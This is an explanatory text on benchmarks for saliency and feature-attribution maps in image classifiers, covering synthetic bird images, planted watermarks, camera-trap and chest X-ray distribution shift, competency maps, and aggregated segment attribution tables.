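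Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed *FunnyBirds* so that they could remove parts of an object without creating unfamiliar images. They generated 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is in distribution. An incomplete bird counts as an example of every species that has all its remaining parts. They estimated how much each part matters by removing it and measuring how far the class score fell. To test an explanation map, they added up its scores within each part and checked whether the totals ranked the parts in the same order as the drops in class score.

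All the methods tested were weak at showing which parts of an image mattered more, although many of their maps highlighted the important areas. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network, but the ranking of methods changed from one network to another.

The correct explanation is harder to define when a bird has more parts than are needed to identify it. Tail, wings and beak alone allow 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 combinations, so in a random set of 50 species, these three parts should be enough to identify about four in five species. Removing the eyes from a bird of one of those species may barely change the network's score, even if the network would use the eyes when another part was missing. Hesse and colleagues accept that treating each part separately simplifies the network, but argue that a saliency map makes the same simplification.

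Semi-synthetic tests keep real photographs and add a feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) first reassigns labels so that the original content predicts them less well, then adds a local mark, such as a watermark, that predicts the new labels. Suppose someone assigns two labels by coin toss and puts a watermark on every image with the first label. No classifier can beat 50% on new images without using the watermark, so one that is right 95% of the time must rely on it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) tests only whether attribution maps reflect that a feature matters more to one network than to another, or more in one image than in another. Some methods were more likely than others to attribute importance to features that mattered less.

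Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to ordinary photographs. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its synthetic settings may look primitive beside real data, but presents them as a controlled environment for examining a method before using it. Hesse and colleagues are more confident, noting that their results agree with several earlier findings on real images. They also tried real backgrounds and textured birds, but left these additions out after finding that the networks learned to ignore them.

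A method's failures on these benchmarks probably carry over to other tasks better than its ranking does. If a method can't find a planted watermark, we have little reason to trust it on a tumour. But if the ranking changes when the same bird images are given to a different network, the method that ranks first on cartoon birds may not rank first on X-rays. These benchmarks were designed to keep every image familiar, so a good result doesn't show how a method behaves on unfamiliar images.

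### Camera traps at a new location

Images that differ naturally from the training data can be used to test explanations without artificially damaging the images. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) used photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. They tested on each location in turn after training on the other three. The score for Grad-CAM maps fell from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on new ones. Even when the network named the animal correctly, some of its maps highlighted tree branches.

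The insertion score, which starts from a blurred picture, may have fallen because the maps were worse, or because the network needs more of a photograph from a new location before it recognises the animal. Running the test with a random order of pixels on photographs from both familiar and new locations would show how much of the fall is not due to the maps.

Li and colleagues treat maps that highlight the branches as unreliable, because the features that identify an animal should be the same everywhere. But if the network did use the branches, the map was faithful and the network was at fault.

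To remedy this, they change how the network is trained. They blend two photographs of the same species from different locations and penalise the network if the map of the blend differs from the same blend of the two photographs' maps. A second penalty favours maps with high scores in only a few places, because maps that spread the score evenly over every image would avoid the first penalty entirely. On photographs from new locations, the insertion score rose from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%.

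An earlier technique used for comparison shows why stable maps aren't enough. It trains networks to give consistent maps when an image is shifted or cropped. Compared with ordinary training, it cut the inconsistency between maps by 61% and was slightly more accurate, but its insertion score was only 0.298. Stability across locations is desirable only if the network uses the same evidence everywhere, because a faithful map has to change when the evidence does.

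### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

A hospital that installs a classifier trained elsewhere wants to know whether a strange-looking saliency map means the diagnosis is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

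They measured how plausible a map was by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's score inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the score, $E$ is 1.5. An evenly spread map has an $E$ of 1. The researchers then calculated how often a correct flag had a higher $E$ than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. They did the same for the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for raising a flag. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with Grad-CAM maps. The last column shows the change when they added $E$ to an error detector they had built from confidence measures and calibrated at the NIH.

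| Hospital | Confidence | Concentration on the chest | Change from adding concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The maps did contain some information in Hanoi, but the combined detector got worse there. At the NIH, among flags of equal confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, at equal confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong less often. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so Grad-CAM alone wasn't responsible. For the second network, a vision transformer, adding concentration changed the result by less than 0.005 at every hospital.

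Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal comes from the mix of diseases. Some findings have more concentrated maps than others, and the networks flagged different findings at each hospital. The NIH labels are also noisy because a program extracted them from written reports. Some apparent false alarms there were probably real findings. Recalibrating with local labels didn't improve the detection of false alarms, but it helped somewhat with findings that DenseNet-121 had missed, by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi.

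The DenseNet result is especially informative because its maps need no baseline and no deleted pixels. The network's last step averages a 10 by 10 grid of features and takes a weighted sum. If $M_c(u)$ is the contribution of grid cell $u$ to class $c$, $f_c$ the class score and $b_c$ a constant, then

$$\sum_u M_c(u) = 100\,(f_c - b_c)$$

The full map therefore divides the score exactly among the grid cells, and Grad-CAM shows the map's positive part. Even such a map couldn't identify false alarms, because a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence in the chest, and the map locates that evidence without showing whether it is good.

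The plausibility measure is coarse, since a map that points to the wrong lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. A different summary of the maps might work better, and the researchers suggest disagreement between methods. They ran no test with radiologists, but they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which showing explanations failed to offset the harm done by a biased model.

### Mapping what the classifier doesn't know

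Another approach is to explain the doubt instead of the label. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, start with a competency score, an estimate of the probability that the predicted label is correct:

$$C(x) \approx P(\text{label correct} \mid x, \text{in distribution}) \times P(\text{in distribution} \mid x)$$

They estimate the second factor from the image's distance to the training classes in the network's feature space, so the score uses information about the training data that an ordinary saliency map lacks. When the score is low, one still has to find which part of the image is responsible.

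One study compared five ways to find which parts of an image are unfamiliar to a classifier. Three compute the network's competency score for altered images: small crops, images with everything but one region masked, and images with one region replaced. A fourth uses the gradient of that score. The fifth hides a region and has an autoencoder fill it in from the network's own features, assuming that the autoencoder will do badly where the content is unfamiliar.

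The test images contained things absent from training: astronauts and buildings on a simulated moon, the digit 2 on German speed-limit signs, and the area around a pavilion in a park. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar pixels each method found, followed by the percentage of familiar pixels it correctly left unmarked.

| Method | Moon | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 70 / 73 | 54 / 21 | 48 / 17 |
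| Masking everything else | 33 / 93 | 20 / 48 | 29 / 44 |
| Replacing one region | 30 / 93 | 32 / 86 | 22 / 67 |
| Gradient of the score | 51 / 88 | 61 / 85 | 81 / 70 |
| Filling in hidden regions | 89 / 99 | 58 / 93 | 79 / 74 |

The three methods that alter the picture and recompute the score did worst overall, as one would expect if masks are unfamiliar to the classifier. A score designed to be lower for unfamiliar images will respond to the mask as well as to the astronaut, so it can't cleanly separate their effects.

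Even the better methods had trouble with the speed signs. Filling in hidden regions was 92% accurate, but the reported figures imply that the digit 2 covers only about 4% of the pixels, so marking nothing would have been about 96% accurate. Only 26% of the pixels the method marked belonged to the digit. Pohland and Tomlin note that a 2 resembles the familiar 3, and that parts of the background may have been less familiar to the network than the digit.

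The two best methods also explain different things. The gradient shows which pixels the competency score depends on, while the autoencoder shows which regions are hard to reconstruct, without using the score. The autoencoder finds unfamiliar objects more reliably, but a region can be hard to reconstruct without being the reason for a low competency score. Pohland and Tomlin therefore see value in combining the methods, and in the park the combination found 90% of the unfamiliar pixels.

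### From single maps to patterns

Even a perfectly faithful map describes only one prediction for one image, so it gives no basis for predicting what the classifier will do with images far from that one. To learn how a classifier behaves, one could run it on many test images and look for patterns in the results, without computing any maps.

The usual reply is that maps collected over many images can reveal a pattern that single maps and accuracy figures hide. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, do this with Segment Attribution Tables. A segmentation program divides each image into named parts, such as eyes, mane or watermark. If $A_p$ is the score of pixel $p$ and segment $i$ contains $Z_i$ pixels, its average score is

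$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{segment } i} A_p$$

The method ranks each image's segments by the size of this average, then averages the ranks over all the images. Because it groups pixels by name rather than by position, it can detect a watermark that appears in different corners of different images.

In one test, researchers trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They made explanation maps for a test set in which every zebra had a watermark. The 12 segments are ranked by importance, with 1 the most important.

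| Zebra training images with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

The watermark's rank rose sharply when 15% of the zebra pictures had the mark. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed close to accuracy on watermarked ones until the share passed 25%, where the gap was 3.6 percentage points. The first row is a useful control. Saliency maps often favour sharp edges, and a watermark has plenty of them, but it ranked near the bottom for the network trained without watermarks.

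This is good evidence that collected maps can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does. But accuracy is an insensitive baseline, because it changes only when a predicted label changes. Adding the watermark to each picture and measuring the change in the probability of "zebra" might have revealed the shortcut just as early, without any maps.

The experiment also doesn't solve the problem of unknown cues. Hinns and Martens included "watermark" in the list of segments because they had put the watermarks there. For the other names, they edited a language model's suggestions of parts typical of the animal, and such a list would be unlikely to include a hospital tag. They acknowledge that choosing the segments takes expert oversight. They did find shortcuts they hadn't planted in a collection of action photographs, where rocks, water and sky often outranked the person, but that collection was designed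 to have biased backgrounds.

Only zebras had watermarks in training, so a horse with a watermark would be out of distribution. The table supports the prediction that a network for which the watermark ranks first should tend to classify that horse as a zebra. Hinns and Martens didn't test this, because they put watermarks only on zebras.
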